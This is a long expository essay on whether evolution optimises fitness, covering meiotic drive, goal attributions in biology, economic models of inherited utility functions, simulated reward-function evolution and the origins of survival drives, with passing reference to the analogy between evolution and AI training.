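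Grafen takes these links to support the idea that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their fitness, or their inclusive fitness where relatives affect one another. His proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, and that every organism faces the same problem. They also assume that the fitness of a behaviour does not depend on how common it is. This excludes the defectors, although later work suggests treating the behaviour of others as part of the environment.

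Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish any of the four claims. A population can be stable even when most of its members lack the fittest combination of gene variants. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. If fitness were 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two, the population would settle with the variant making up one ninth of all copies of the gene. About 79% of newborns would have no copy, 20% would have one and 1% would have two. Average fitness would be as high as it can be with these two variants, yet about four in five newborns would not have the fittest combination. A population in which everyone had one copy would not stay that way, because half of the children would have either none or two.

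Populations may never settle. In another of Sotala's textbook examples, some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. These bacteria spread until every survivor has the antidote. Making the toxin then wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither spread until toxin-makers can invade again. Each type beats the one before it, as in rock, paper, scissors, but the bacteria never get closer to an optimum.

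The biologist Peter Hammerstein has proposed a weaker claim about the long run. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, and a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could end it. At the final stop, each organism would be doing the best it could given what the others did. But the population gets there only if the right mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough, and we cannot tell from theory alone how often that happens.

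Birch suggests that when biologists find a trait close to the best available, they can ask what conditions allowed selection to produce it, and then test whether those conditions held. This makes fitness maximisation a question to settle trait by trait. The approach seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps the method that behavioural researchers find useful without treating maximisation as a law.

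### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

An animal can also lose offspring because of one of its own genes. In sexual species, each of a parent's two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of reaching each offspring. Some variants reach more than half of the offspring, a pattern biologists call meiotic drive.

If each animal in a species has ten young, an ordinary variant present in one copy reaches five of them on average. A driving variant that reduces the number of young to eight but gets into 90% of them reaches 7.2. It therefore spreads when it is rare, even though its carriers have fewer young. If two copies do no more harm than one, the variant can spread until every animal has it. There is then no other variant left for it to displace, and each animal has eight young instead of ten.

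Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a few genes of their own. In most flowering plants, these genes pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial variant that stops a plant from making pollen therefore loses nothing, and it gains if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. The plant's other genes lose the offspring that its pollen would have fathered.

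Both cases are compatible with the Price equation, as long as we apply it to genes and measure a gene's fitness by the number of copies it leaves. They are a problem for the idea that selection always makes organisms better at reproducing, because a gene can spread even when it reduces the reproduction of the organism that carries it.

### When does it make sense to talk about goals?

The philosopher Samir Okasha has examined when biologists are justified in speaking of evolved things as agents with goals. One example in his *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) is a female rat that kills her malformed young. Biologists may say that she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. They usually mean that the behaviour makes sense as a way of leaving more descendants and evolved for that reason, not that the rat has reasoned about what to do.

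Gardner (2019) defends the language of agents and goals as a working tool. People find some logical problems much easier when they are restated in these terms, and he argues that biologists benefit in the same way. Thinking of organisms as agents helps them notice effects they might miss if they tracked only gene frequencies.

Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes treating the products of evolution, such as rats, as agents from treating natural selection itself as an agent. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often leads to confusion.

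The main condition for treating an organism as an agent is what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. The plant that makes no pollen fails this test because we can explain its sterility by the benefit to the mitochondrial gene, but not by any benefit to the plant. Here it may help to treat the gene as the agent, though only in a thin sense. A gene does not adjust its behaviour to circumstances, and the only basis for saying that it has a goal is that its effects helped it to displace rival variants.

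Wilson replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People often have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. It also isn't always clear when we have to treat the gene, rather than the organism, as the agent. In the red fire ant, workers with a particular variant of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. Biologists often describe this as a gene eliminating its rivals, but Wilson points out that we could equally describe it as something the workers do. He seems right that the facts don't require either description. Okasha's condition works better as advice about when talk of goals is likely to mislead than as a strict test.

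The case that natural selection itself has a goal is much weaker. Okasha discusses two marks of goal-directed behaviour proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. A goal-directed system can reach the same end by different routes, and it adjusts when something pushes it off course. A swallow flying south does both, since it can set out from many places and correct its course after a storm. If high average fitness were selection's goal, we would expect something to counteract the spread of the defectors. But nothing in the process responds to the falling average, which keeps falling until no cooperators are left.

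Even when an organism has a goal, that goal may differ from the benefit that made the behaviour spread. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can show by moving an artificial light. The behaviour probably evolved because it brought some other benefit linked to light, such as avoiding predators.

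### Is fitness the target of selection or a measure of it?

Sotala argues that natural selection acts on particular traits, such as dark wings or thick fur, and that fitness measures how strongly it acts on them. He thinks it is a mistake to say that evolution "optimised" humans for fitness, because this treats selection as a process with a target. He makes this argument in reply to an analogy between evolution and the training of AI systems.

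He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder has 100 moths and, for simplicity, a single gene controls their colour. Thirty-six moths have two copies of the light variant, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all 36 of the lightest moths, 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the darkest. Each moth kept contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

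The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120, or 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the two fitness values show how strongly the breeder favoured light moths over dark ones. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness.

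Peppered moths in England were mostly light until soot darkened the trees in industrial areas. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see, and they became common. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. Sotala concludes that selection had no single target during this history, and that "fitness" was a label for whichever colour was doing better at the time.

A commenter on Sotala's essay objects that cause and effect run in different directions in breeding and in the wild. The breeder starts with a preference for a colour, and that preference causes the difference in fitness. In the wild, where no one is choosing a colour, dark moths spread because they survive and reproduce better on sooty trees. If the trees change, so does the colour, but the moths that survive and reproduce better still become more common. The commenter argues that if we have to name one target, survival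 and reproduction are a better candidate than any colour.

Another reply is that selection would have favoured one strategy all along. An animal whose ancestors lived through both cold and warm periods would always have done well to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, much as some animals grow a thicker coat each winter. If this rule were extended to every possible environment, an organism that followed it would always do whatever was best for its fitness, and selection would always have favoured it.

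No organism follows such a rule. The usual explanation is that a longer rule needs more genes or more brain, and a dragonfly could not feed a brain large enough to work out the best action in every situation. Unused parts of the rule would also decay. If the climate stays warm for 10,000 generations, a mutation that ruins the response to cold does no harm, so selection does not remove it. A second commenter adds that a mutation that made people care directly about their genetic fitness might have spread quickly, but could hardly have arisen, because it would have needed a mind that already understood the concept and a small genetic change that attached a desire to it.

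This reply weakens Sotala's argument that there was no constant target, because we would expect the favoured trait to change if selection favoured the complete strategy but could produce only small pieces of it. His more limited point still stands. To explain why moths have the wings they have, or why people have the desires they have, we need to know which variants were available and what they did in a particular environment, not just that selection favours fitness.

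### Frequency, numbers or persistence?

People who describe evolution as optimising something disagree about what it optimises. The main candidates are a variant's share of the population, its total number of copies, and how long it lasts.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell prefers total numbers as the measure of fitness. He estimates that by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. A critic replied with an example of two genes. The first makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The second makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy helps the whole species.

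Some invented figures show what happens to the first gene. While it is rare, animals without it leave 1.2 surviving offspring each, and carriers leave 1.26. Once it is nearly universal, the harm it does has reduced these figures to 0.72 and 0.756. Carriers do 5% better than the others throughout, so the gene's share keeps rising towards 100%. By then the population is shrinking by about a quarter in each generation, and unless something changes it will die out. The second gene disappears, although a population full of its carriers would have flourished. (If its benefits went mainly to relatives, who were likely to carry it too, Hamilton's rule might save it.)

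Selection within a species therefore favours genes that gain a larger share, even when this leads to fewer copies. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten would still spread, and its share would be 100% if all ten carried it. Another commenter on Cannell's essay objects that evolution therefore cannot be about share. The example is a reason not to admire the gene, but it does not show that evolution was aiming at something better, because the arithmetic of selection contains no such goal.

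Cannell's best argument is that selection also operates between groups and species. A species that dies out takes its harmful genes with it, so the species that remain may be those that had some protection. Many organisms have defences against genes that copy themselves even when this harms the rest of the genome. But selection within a species is enough to explain these defences, because an animal's other genes do better when they suppress a harmful one. Selection between species probably has some effect, but it is likely to be much weaker than selection between individuals, because species rarely go extinct and selection therefore has far fewer opportunities to act on them.

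Persistence is the broadest of the three candidates. On this view, evolution favours whatever lasts, which could include genes, species, customs and even mountains. The idea gives little help in predicting which variant will spread, although we see only things that have lasted. The harmful gene spreads even though it shortens the life of its species, and a boulder can last for millions of years without leaving descendants.

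Share is therefore the best of the three measures for predicting changes within a population, but that doesn't make it evolution's goal. Another of Cannell's critics points out that the history of life fits many descriptions equally well. We could say that evolution has favoured copies of genes made of DNA, copies in any molecule that works like DNA, or copies of the same information in any form. All three fit the evidence so far, because genes that pass from parent to offspring have almost always been made of DNA or its close relative RNA. If our descendants replaced their DNA with some other molecule, they would be a complete failure by the first description but might be a great success by the others. A person could settle the matter by saying which one they meant, but natural selection has no intentions.

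## Why do organisms want food and safety rather than descendants?

Genetic variants spread when their carriers leave more descendants. No known animal wants descendants and nothing else, though such an animal might seem to be the ideal product of selection, since it would eat, hide or mate exactly when doing so led to more descendants. Most animals probably don't know that mating produces young. People do know, but they enjoy food for its own sake and keep their appetite after they have had all the children they want.

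Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and usually take that ranking as given. A few have asked why natural selection would produce a ranking that includes meals and warmth rather than one that counts only offspring.

### An owner and a manager

In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows far more about the firm's daily running, so the owner leaves most decisions to the manager and tries to set the right incentives. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the manager as the agent. Ken Binmore proposed the comparison with evolution in 1994.

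Selection shapes preferences only by what helped an animal's ancestors on average, over far more lives than any one animal could observe. An animal can therefore inherit a taste for ripe fruit, but it has to find out for itself where the fruit is this week.

In Robson and Robalino's model, an animal divides its time between several foods and decides where to look for each. How fast it reproduces depends on how much of each food it gets. Suppose an hour in the valley yields six fruits or two nuts, an hour on the ridge yields three fruits or five nuts, and the animal does best on a mixture. If these yields never changed, selection could produce an animal that automatically picked fruit in the valley and nuts on the ridge, without needing to like either. But if the two places swapped yields one year, this animal would get half the fruit and two fifths of the nuts it could have gathered. An animal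 that liked a mixed diet and looked for the best place to find each food would go to the ridge for fruit and the valley for nuts.

In the model, the best arrangement is for the animal to inherit a utility function, shaped by selection, that weights each food by its effect on reproduction. The animal then uses what it knows about the area to choose how to maximize that function.

A utility function is also a compact way to store preferences. Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that *N* foods form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. An animal with a separate instruction for each pair of 100 foods would need 4,950 instructions. If it gave each food a score, it would need 100 scores and a rule for choosing the higher one.

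### Why not learn from offspring?

Robson argues that an animal whose utility function counted only offspring would have far too little data to learn what to eat. It could try different foods and keep to whichever was followed by the most young, but an animal in a stable population has only about one surviving offspring on average, or two per couple.

Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has the reverse probabilities and averages 4/3. One type of animal tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. The animal therefore commits to A with a probability of only 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

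Once these experimenters have committed, they average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3, or 14/9 offspring. Animals born with a preference for A average 5/3, which is about 7% more. If the two types start in equal numbers and we count only the offspring that follow the commitment, the animals born preferring A outnumber the experimenters by about four to one after 20 generations. More trials would help the experimenters only slowly. Three trials of each option would take six rounds of breeding, and an experimenter would still commit to B about one time in five.

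The inherited preference is useful only while A remains the better option. If the two options swapped payoffs, animals born preferring A would average 4/3 offspring, while animals that experiment would still average 14/9, so their numbers would grow by about 17% a generation relative to the others. We should therefore expect animals to inherit preferences for things that were good for reproduction over very long periods, such as food and warmth, and to learn about things that change faster.

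An animal can learn much more quickly from food than from offspring because it eats much more often than it breeds. In an experiment that Robson describes, John Krebs and colleagues gave great tits a choice between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible return. They could do this because they saw the result of each attempt at once. A bird that compared the sources by how many chicks each helped it raise would probably die before it learned which was better.

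Robson compares utility to the way the chess program Deep Blue evaluated positions. Chess is too complicated for a program to follow every line of play to the end, so Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the pieces and the position. The scores were useful because they had correlated with winning in many earlier games. A full stomach is like a good score because it correlated with reproduction over many earlier generations.

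### How strong should an inherited taste be?

A utility function that counted only offspring would be good enough for an animal born knowing everything its ancestors' history could teach it, but no animal is born with such knowledge (Rayo and Robson, 2012, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*). Some research suggests that people prefer the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own, which would benefit their children. If so, they act on the smell without knowing anything about immune systems.

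At the other extreme, an animal's likes could depend on every detail of its situation, so that it always wanted only the best action. It would then be an automaton with no reason to think. Real tastes respond to circumstances, as when a cold drink is pleasant on a hot day, but much more coarsely. Rayo and Robson therefore study an animal that lacks its ancestors' information and whose utility function does not adjust to local information.

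Suppose an animal has to decide how much fat to put on before winter, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best amount. Its own observations suggest a mild winter and 4 units of fat. Its ancestors' experience suggests 10 units and is three times as precise. The best choice is the average of the two figures weighted by their precision, which is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4, or 8.5 units. An animal that cared only about offspring and had only its own observations would choose 4.

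Rayo and Robson show that the following utility function leads the animal to the best choice:

*U* = *y* − (*λ*/(1 − *λ*)) × (*x* − *s*)²,

where

- *y* is the animal's fitness, measured in offspring;
- *x* is the amount of fat it chooses;
- *s* is the amount that ancestral experience favours;
- *λ* is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience.

Here *λ* is ¾, so the second term has a weight of 3. The animal maximizes its utility by minimizing (*x* − 4)² + 3(*x* − 10)², which gives *x* = 8.5. It knows nothing about its ancestors' winters, but it likes being fat, and this preference moves its choice towards 10 by the right amount.

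This animal has reason to think that 4 units of food would be best for reproduction, yet it prefers 8.5. Rayo and Robson's model therefore explains both why food is pleasant and how selection could favour an animal that would knowingly accept fewer offspring in exchange for more food.

Inherited desires and fears should be weaker where the individual's own information is better. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are a greater danger there overall than polar bears, because hikers meet so many more of them, but hikers worry more about bears. There is rarely a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong inherited fear of one seldom prevents anything useful. People often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on what they can see from the bank. The example fits the model, but it is an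 anecdote and has other possible explanations. People may, for instance, fear bears more because they have heard more stories about them.

The model also doesn't explain how selection would arrive at the best utility function. Rayo and Robson let "Nature" choose it directly, as a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error. Birch's doubts about maximising apply here too. The necessary variants may never have arisen, so the model is better evidence about which tastes would have been useful than about which we have.

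### Why an uneaten steak is hard to ignore

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from a different limitation, which is that an animal may draw the wrong conclusions even from plenty of evidence. A taste can make up for a mistaken belief. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that mutations can easily make the desire for sex stronger or weaker, but it is much harder for them to produce a person who knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and how this varies with a partner's age and health.

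In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a piece of food. The animal estimates that accepting will raise its chance of surviving to breed by *δ*, while the true effect is Δ. If it gets pleasure *y* from eating, on a scale where successful reproduction is worth 1, it accepts when *y* + *δ* is above zero. If *δ* always equalled Δ, the best *y* would be zero, because the animal would eat when eating was useful without needing to enjoy it.

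Suppose that the true benefit of eating is on average 0.1 + 0.5δ*, where δ* is the animal's estimate of that benefit. The true benefit is zero when the estimate is −0.2, so selection favours adding a pleasure of 0.2, which makes the animal undecided at that estimate. Selection favours this pleasure even if the animal usually overrates food. If it typically estimates the benefit at 0.6, the true benefit is only 0.4, but it would eat in those cases anyway. The pleasure changes its behaviour only when its estimate is between −0.2 and 0, and in that range it underrates food.

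The less reliable the animal's judgement is, the stronger the pleasure has to be. If the true effect were 0.1 + 0.1*δ*, the best strength for the pleasure would be 1, enough to override almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. We have some control over it, but the urge becomes irresistible within seconds, presumably because people hardly ever had good reasons not to blink.

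An animal's judgement may be more reliable in some situations than in others. Someone deciding whether to hunt may know a good deal about the dangers and the movements of the herd. Someone with a steak in front of them has to judge whether they can safely go without it, which depends on the chance of famine. Even many years of plenty are poor evidence that next year will be safe. Selection should therefore give people's judgement more influence over whether they hunt than over whether they eat.

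Suppose that the best push towards eating is 0.1 for a steak that a person would have to hunt for and 0.4 for one on the table. A single level of pleasure cannot produce both pushes. But steak could give a pleasure of 0.1 in both cases, and leaving a visible steak uneaten could cause a discomfort of 0.3. Before a hunt, no steak is in sight, so only the pleasure counts and the push is 0.1. At the table, the discomfort adds to the pleasure and the push is 0.4.

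This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner. They are happiest with the nuts out of sight, less happy eating them, and least happy looking at them without eating any. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of inner conflict could have been useful to our ancestors, so it isn't necessarily a fault that appeared when food became plentiful.

Their argument assumes that people cannot adjust their beliefs well enough to each situation. This assumption seems reasonable, but the model does not show that temptation evolved for this purpose. Seeing and smelling cashews might remind us how good they taste, and the discomfort might be a side effect of wanting something and not having it. To favour their explanation, we would need evidence that unchosen options bother people most where their ancestors' judgement was least reliable.

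### Could an organism aim at fitness itself?

The economists' models suggest that animals would do badly if they cared only about offspring. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) goes further, arguing that no organism could be an all-purpose fitness maximiser, even in principle.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that an animal needs cues to make decisions, and that a cue is useful only if it goes along with some outcome. For most of human history, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so a lack of sexual interest in childhood companions helped people avoid inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Tooby and Cosmides report that these children tended not to be attracted to one another later, so the same cue led them to avoid suitable partners. The strength of this effect is disputed.

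Across all possible environments, any cue could accompany any outcome. A rule that had to work in all of them could not rely on any cue, so it could only choose at random. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the idea of a mechanism that maximises fitness in every environment is incoherent.

This conclusion follows, but it does not rule out a mechanism that finds the fittest action in most real environments. An organism has to cope only with the environments it might actually meet, not with every possible one. The environments it might meet have a great deal in common; for example, fire burns in all of them.

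The same paper's second, more persuasive point is that an animal can't observe fitness when it acts, because fitness lies in the future. An animal choosing between two berries can't see or smell how many grandchildren each will lead to. It has to go by something it can detect now, such as sweetness. Sweetness is a proxy, meaning something an organism pursues that was correlated with reproduction in its ancestors' environment.

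The biologist Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that humans can read their social situation and determine "with reasonable certainty" which behaviour will maximise their inclusive fitness. Richard Alexander and Paul Turke suggested that conscious planning makes this possible. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an adaptation that lets people live in many kinds of environment. But a planner needs a goal and some way to recognise progress towards it. Planning can help someone who wants a good meal invent a new way to catch fish, but it did not create their taste for fish.

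People can, however, adopt new goals. A person who has learned some biology could decide to have as many descendants as possible and pursue this quite effectively, using medical advice and measuring progress with family records. A mind can therefore aim at descendants, but such a person learned the aim rather than inheriting it.

Saying that people want sweetness predicts their behaviour better than saying that they want fitness and misjudge how to get it. The second description treats an appetite as an estimate of fitness, so an animal that eats something sweet and useless has made a wrong estimate, much as a chess program does when it misjudges a position. The two descriptions differ in more than wording because they make different predictions. If liking sweetness were only an estimate of food value, people should stop liking saccharin when they learn that it contains no energy, but they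 usually go on liking it. Tooby and Cosmides later expressed this by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers.

### Selectors that stand in for death

The psychologist Donald Campbell called an animal's senses, feelings and habits of thought "vicarious selectors" because they reject bad options in place of natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. If no animal could taste bitterness, poisonous berries would kill those that ate them, and selection would slowly favour animals that happened to avoid such berries. An animal that dislikes the taste rejects the berry within a second and survives.

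The simplest selectors respond to what is happening now. A swimming bacterium changes direction when it senses food becoming scarcer or poison more concentrated. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn. An animal that remembers the pain can avoid thorn bushes on sight, and a person can plan a route that never goes near them. Campbell saw these selectors as a hierarchy in which the later ones reject an option before the earlier ones have to.

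Robson describes a 1997 experiment that seems to show feelings acting as selectors in people. Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked volunteers to choose cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, and made money overall. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and lost money overall. Healthy volunteers began to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed signs of stress when they considered the bad ones. Volunteers with damage to a region at the front of the brain showed no such stress, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood that these lost money. Other researchers have questioned whether the healthy volunteers were really unaware of their reasons. The injured volunteers' behaviour is more relevant here, because it suggests that knowing which option is better may not be enough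 to make someone choose it without an accompanying feeling.

Vicarious selectors, such as a taste for sweetness, can mislead organisms, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Selection removes a systematic mistake only if it reduces fitness more than the behaviour otherwise increases it, and if some variant avoids the mistake. Jumpy animals still react to false alarms, for example, so Heylighen's view that selection ruthlessly removes organisms that make systematic mistakes is too strong.

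Heylighen also disagrees with the economists about whether animals have a utility function. He argues that the many selectors work on different problems and timescales, and that the organism never combines them into a single score. Robson and Robalino argue that utility is measurable brain activity that drives choice, not just a convenient description of behaviour.

A hungry animal that sees a fox cannot feed and flee at the same time, and Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the brain has mechanisms for deciding which need comes first. These mechanisms do not have to measure every need on one scale. A rule that fear overrides hunger whenever a predator is close would be enough here. A common scale would be more useful for less urgent choices, such as between two foods. It therefore seems likely that animals use both methods, and that a utility function describes some of their choices much better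 than others.

### How can a genome specify a value?

Genes influence what an organism wants by shaping how its body and brain develop, so an inherited value has to begin with something a developing brain can be built to do. The simplest case is a direct connection between a sense and a response. For example, receptors on the tongue detect sugar, and a newborn enjoys the taste without having learned what sugar is.

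A gosling needs to follow its mother, but its genes can't specify what she looks like, because mothers look different in each generation. Tooby and Cosmides describe the solution as a rule roughly like "learn the appearance of the first large moving thing that stays close to you after hatching". In the wild, this is nearly always the mother. Biologists call the process imprinting, and domestic chicks do it too. Chicks that have never seen a hen also tend to approach things with a head and neck, which helps direct their learning toward a hen.

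Similar rules can cover many other things. In each case, the genes specify how to find the object and how to respond to it, and the individual learns from experience what the object is. Rats will try a new food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it elsewhere on that rat's body. A human child can learn who its mother is from who feeds and cares for it. An animal can learn to fear whatever makes others of its species shriek and run.

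Genes can also make some lessons easier to learn than others. Rayo and Robson cite experiments with monkeys, which are not born afraid of snakes but quickly become so after seeing another monkey react to one with fear. It is much harder to make them afraid of flowers in the same way.

Abstract values are harder for evolution to build in. The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* discusses a young bird that must practise for a long time before it sings well. If practice felt good only when the bird was improving, a slow learner would lose interest, although it needs the practice most. A desire to sing well one day would solve the problem, but most birds probably can't form that thought. Even if they could, their genes would need a way to find that thought in the brain and mark it as desirable. A plain urge to sing often, together with a separate signal for how well each attempt matched a remembered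 song, would be much easier to build.

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a more general version of this argument in 2022. People form concepts such as death, family and wealth during their lives, and each brain may store them differently. Genes are fixed before this happens, so Turner argued that they can't refer directly to the learned concepts, as an instruction to fear death or love one's family would have to. In his view, genes can only specify simpler reactions, and the values must develop from these through learning.

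One reply is that some learned abilities develop in predictable places. The area that responds most strongly to faces is in roughly the same part of the brain in most people, so genes might connect it to other areas without encoding any particular face. Another reply is that genes can give a concept value indirectly. If a child feels comforted whenever a certain person picks it up, the concept of that person will acquire value, wherever the brain stores it. Turner's account allows for this second possibility. His argument therefore seems to show that there is a limit to how directly genes can specify values, but it doesn't rule out any particular value.

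People love their children, rather than how many descendants they will have, partly because they can perceive their children. A baby's face, cry and smell, and the years a parent spends close to it, can trigger inherited reactions, and learning can build a lasting attachment on them. A parent cannot perceive how many descendants they will have in 200 years, so that number does not trigger such reactions.

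Organisms can also learn to want new things. Money has no smell that our ancestors could have evolved to like, but people learn that it leads to food, comfort and status. Rayo and Robson call it a secondary argument of utility, because people want it as a means to other things. *Reward Function Design*, a guide for people who build learning systems, describes a similar process in machines, in which the system learns to estimate how much built-in reward each situation will lead to and uses the estimate to plan. The estimate is usually good in familiar conditions but can be wrong in new ones. If human learning works this way, our learned values are proxies for inherited rewards, which are proxies for reproduction.

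### Evolving rewards in a computer

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of hunger, but they can let simulated animals inherit different reward functions and see which do best. A reward function is the rule that defines which outcomes count as good for a learning system, and by how much. The survey *Learning and evolution* explains that a learner needs one because an animal's senses supply a huge amount of information, but only very indirect evidence of how well the animal is doing or how it should change its behaviour. Evolution may be able to turn some of that information into a signal the animal can learn from.

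Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature had two small neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. One network rated how good the creature's situation was. The creature inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The other network controlled the creature's actions and changed as the creature learned. If an action led to a situation that the first network rated as better, the creature became more likely to repeat it.

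Nobody programmed the creatures in the simulation with particular values. Those that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator died, so inherited judgements that guided learning well could spread. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than those that could do only one. The simulation was an early demonstration that selection can shape the goals an animal learns to pursue, as well as its behaviour.

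In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define the optimal reward function for a learner as the one that gives it the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. This reward function need not be fitness itself.

They tested this guess with a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners differed from one world to the next. Eating kept the animal from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no points, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The animal lived for 75,000 steps and learned by trial and error which actions led to reward.

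Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the rewards they gave an agent for being hungry or not and thirsty or not, in each of the four combinations.

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry most of the time, so the first two rows mattered most. In those rows, thirst carried a small penalty of 0.04, although it did not count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. A reward function that gave points for eating and zero for everything else did very badly.

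Only a fairly narrow range of penalties for thirst, around 0.04, did better than no penalty. When the penalty was too large, animals drank more often but ate less, because avoiding thirst had become more rewarding than looking for food.

The animal benefited from disliking thirst because its time and learning ability were limited. With unlimited experience, it could have learned that drinking let it eat later, so a reward for eating might have been enough. In a limited life, a direct dislike of thirst taught it to drink much sooner. A grant summary on Grantome states the general principle that a designer's goals and an agent's goals may need to differ when the agent has limited computing power, and it treats evolution as one such designer.

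The experiment also matches the division of labour in Robson and Robalino's model. The reward function depended only on hunger and thirst, which worked the same way in every world, while the animal had to learn where the food and water were. The experiment's main weakness as a model of evolution is that Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on their list, whereas selection can act only on the variants that arise. The narrow range of useful penalties suggests that a population might need some time to find one.

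In another set of experiments, the simulated animals could open boxes. In one version, the boxes contained food only during the second half of an animal's life. The best reward functions made opening boxes rewarding from the start. Young animals spent time opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness then, but they were already good at opening boxes by the time food appeared. An observer who saw only the first half of their lives would probably have said they were playing.

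## Where does the will to live come from, and where does it stop?

Variants that prevent early deaths spread, because a dead animal leaves no more young. Wariness spread this way among the small animals that bolted at a rustle. But early deaths have many causes, and the remedies differ. A starving animal has to search for food, while one that smells a fox has to keep still or run. Selection has therefore produced separate drives, each with its own triggers, rather than a single desire to stay alive.

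The main trigger for the urge to breathe is carbon dioxide building up in the blood, not a shortage of oxygen. For nearly all of our ancestors the two went together, because a choking animal had both. But if an aircraft cabin slowly loses pressure, a pilot runs short of oxygen while still breathing out carbon dioxide normally, and may feel well even as the lack of oxygen impairs their judgement. Air forces train pilots to notice other symptoms, such as tingling fingers, because the urge to breathe is a poor guide to low oxygen.

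Pain makes an animal pull away from a flame and rest a broken leg. The few people born unable to feel pain can understand that burns and fractures are dangerous, but they often injure themselves badly because nothing makes them stop in time. Hunger has to begin long before an animal is close to starving, since finding food takes time and strength. A small bird can burn most of its fat in one winter night, so if it became hungry only when it was weak, it would often be too late to find food.

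An animal that balances these drives well may look as if it had a single aim. Suppose a bird with little fat has a 20% chance of starving overnight if it stays in cover, and a 5% chance of being killed by a hawk if it goes out to feed. It is more likely to survive if it feeds. If it has plenty of fat and only a 1% chance of starving, it is safer in cover. A bird whose hunger grows as its fat runs down, and whose fear of hawks stays the same, can get both choices right without comparing its chances of dying or knowing that it can die.

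### One survival instinct or many drives?

Some psychologists think that people have a general motive to stay alive. This motive is central to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986 and based on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, people are inclined to stay alive, as other animals are, but only people know that they will die. This knowledge could overwhelm them with terror. They control this terror by believing in their culture's view of the world, which may promise an afterlife or a lasting legacy, and by feeling that they live up to its standards.

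*On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical experiment. Researchers asked Christian volunteers to think about either their own death or another topic, and then to rate two people who were very similar except that one was Christian and the other Jewish. Volunteers who had thought about the other topic rated the two about equally, while those who had thought about death liked the Christian more and the Jewish person less.

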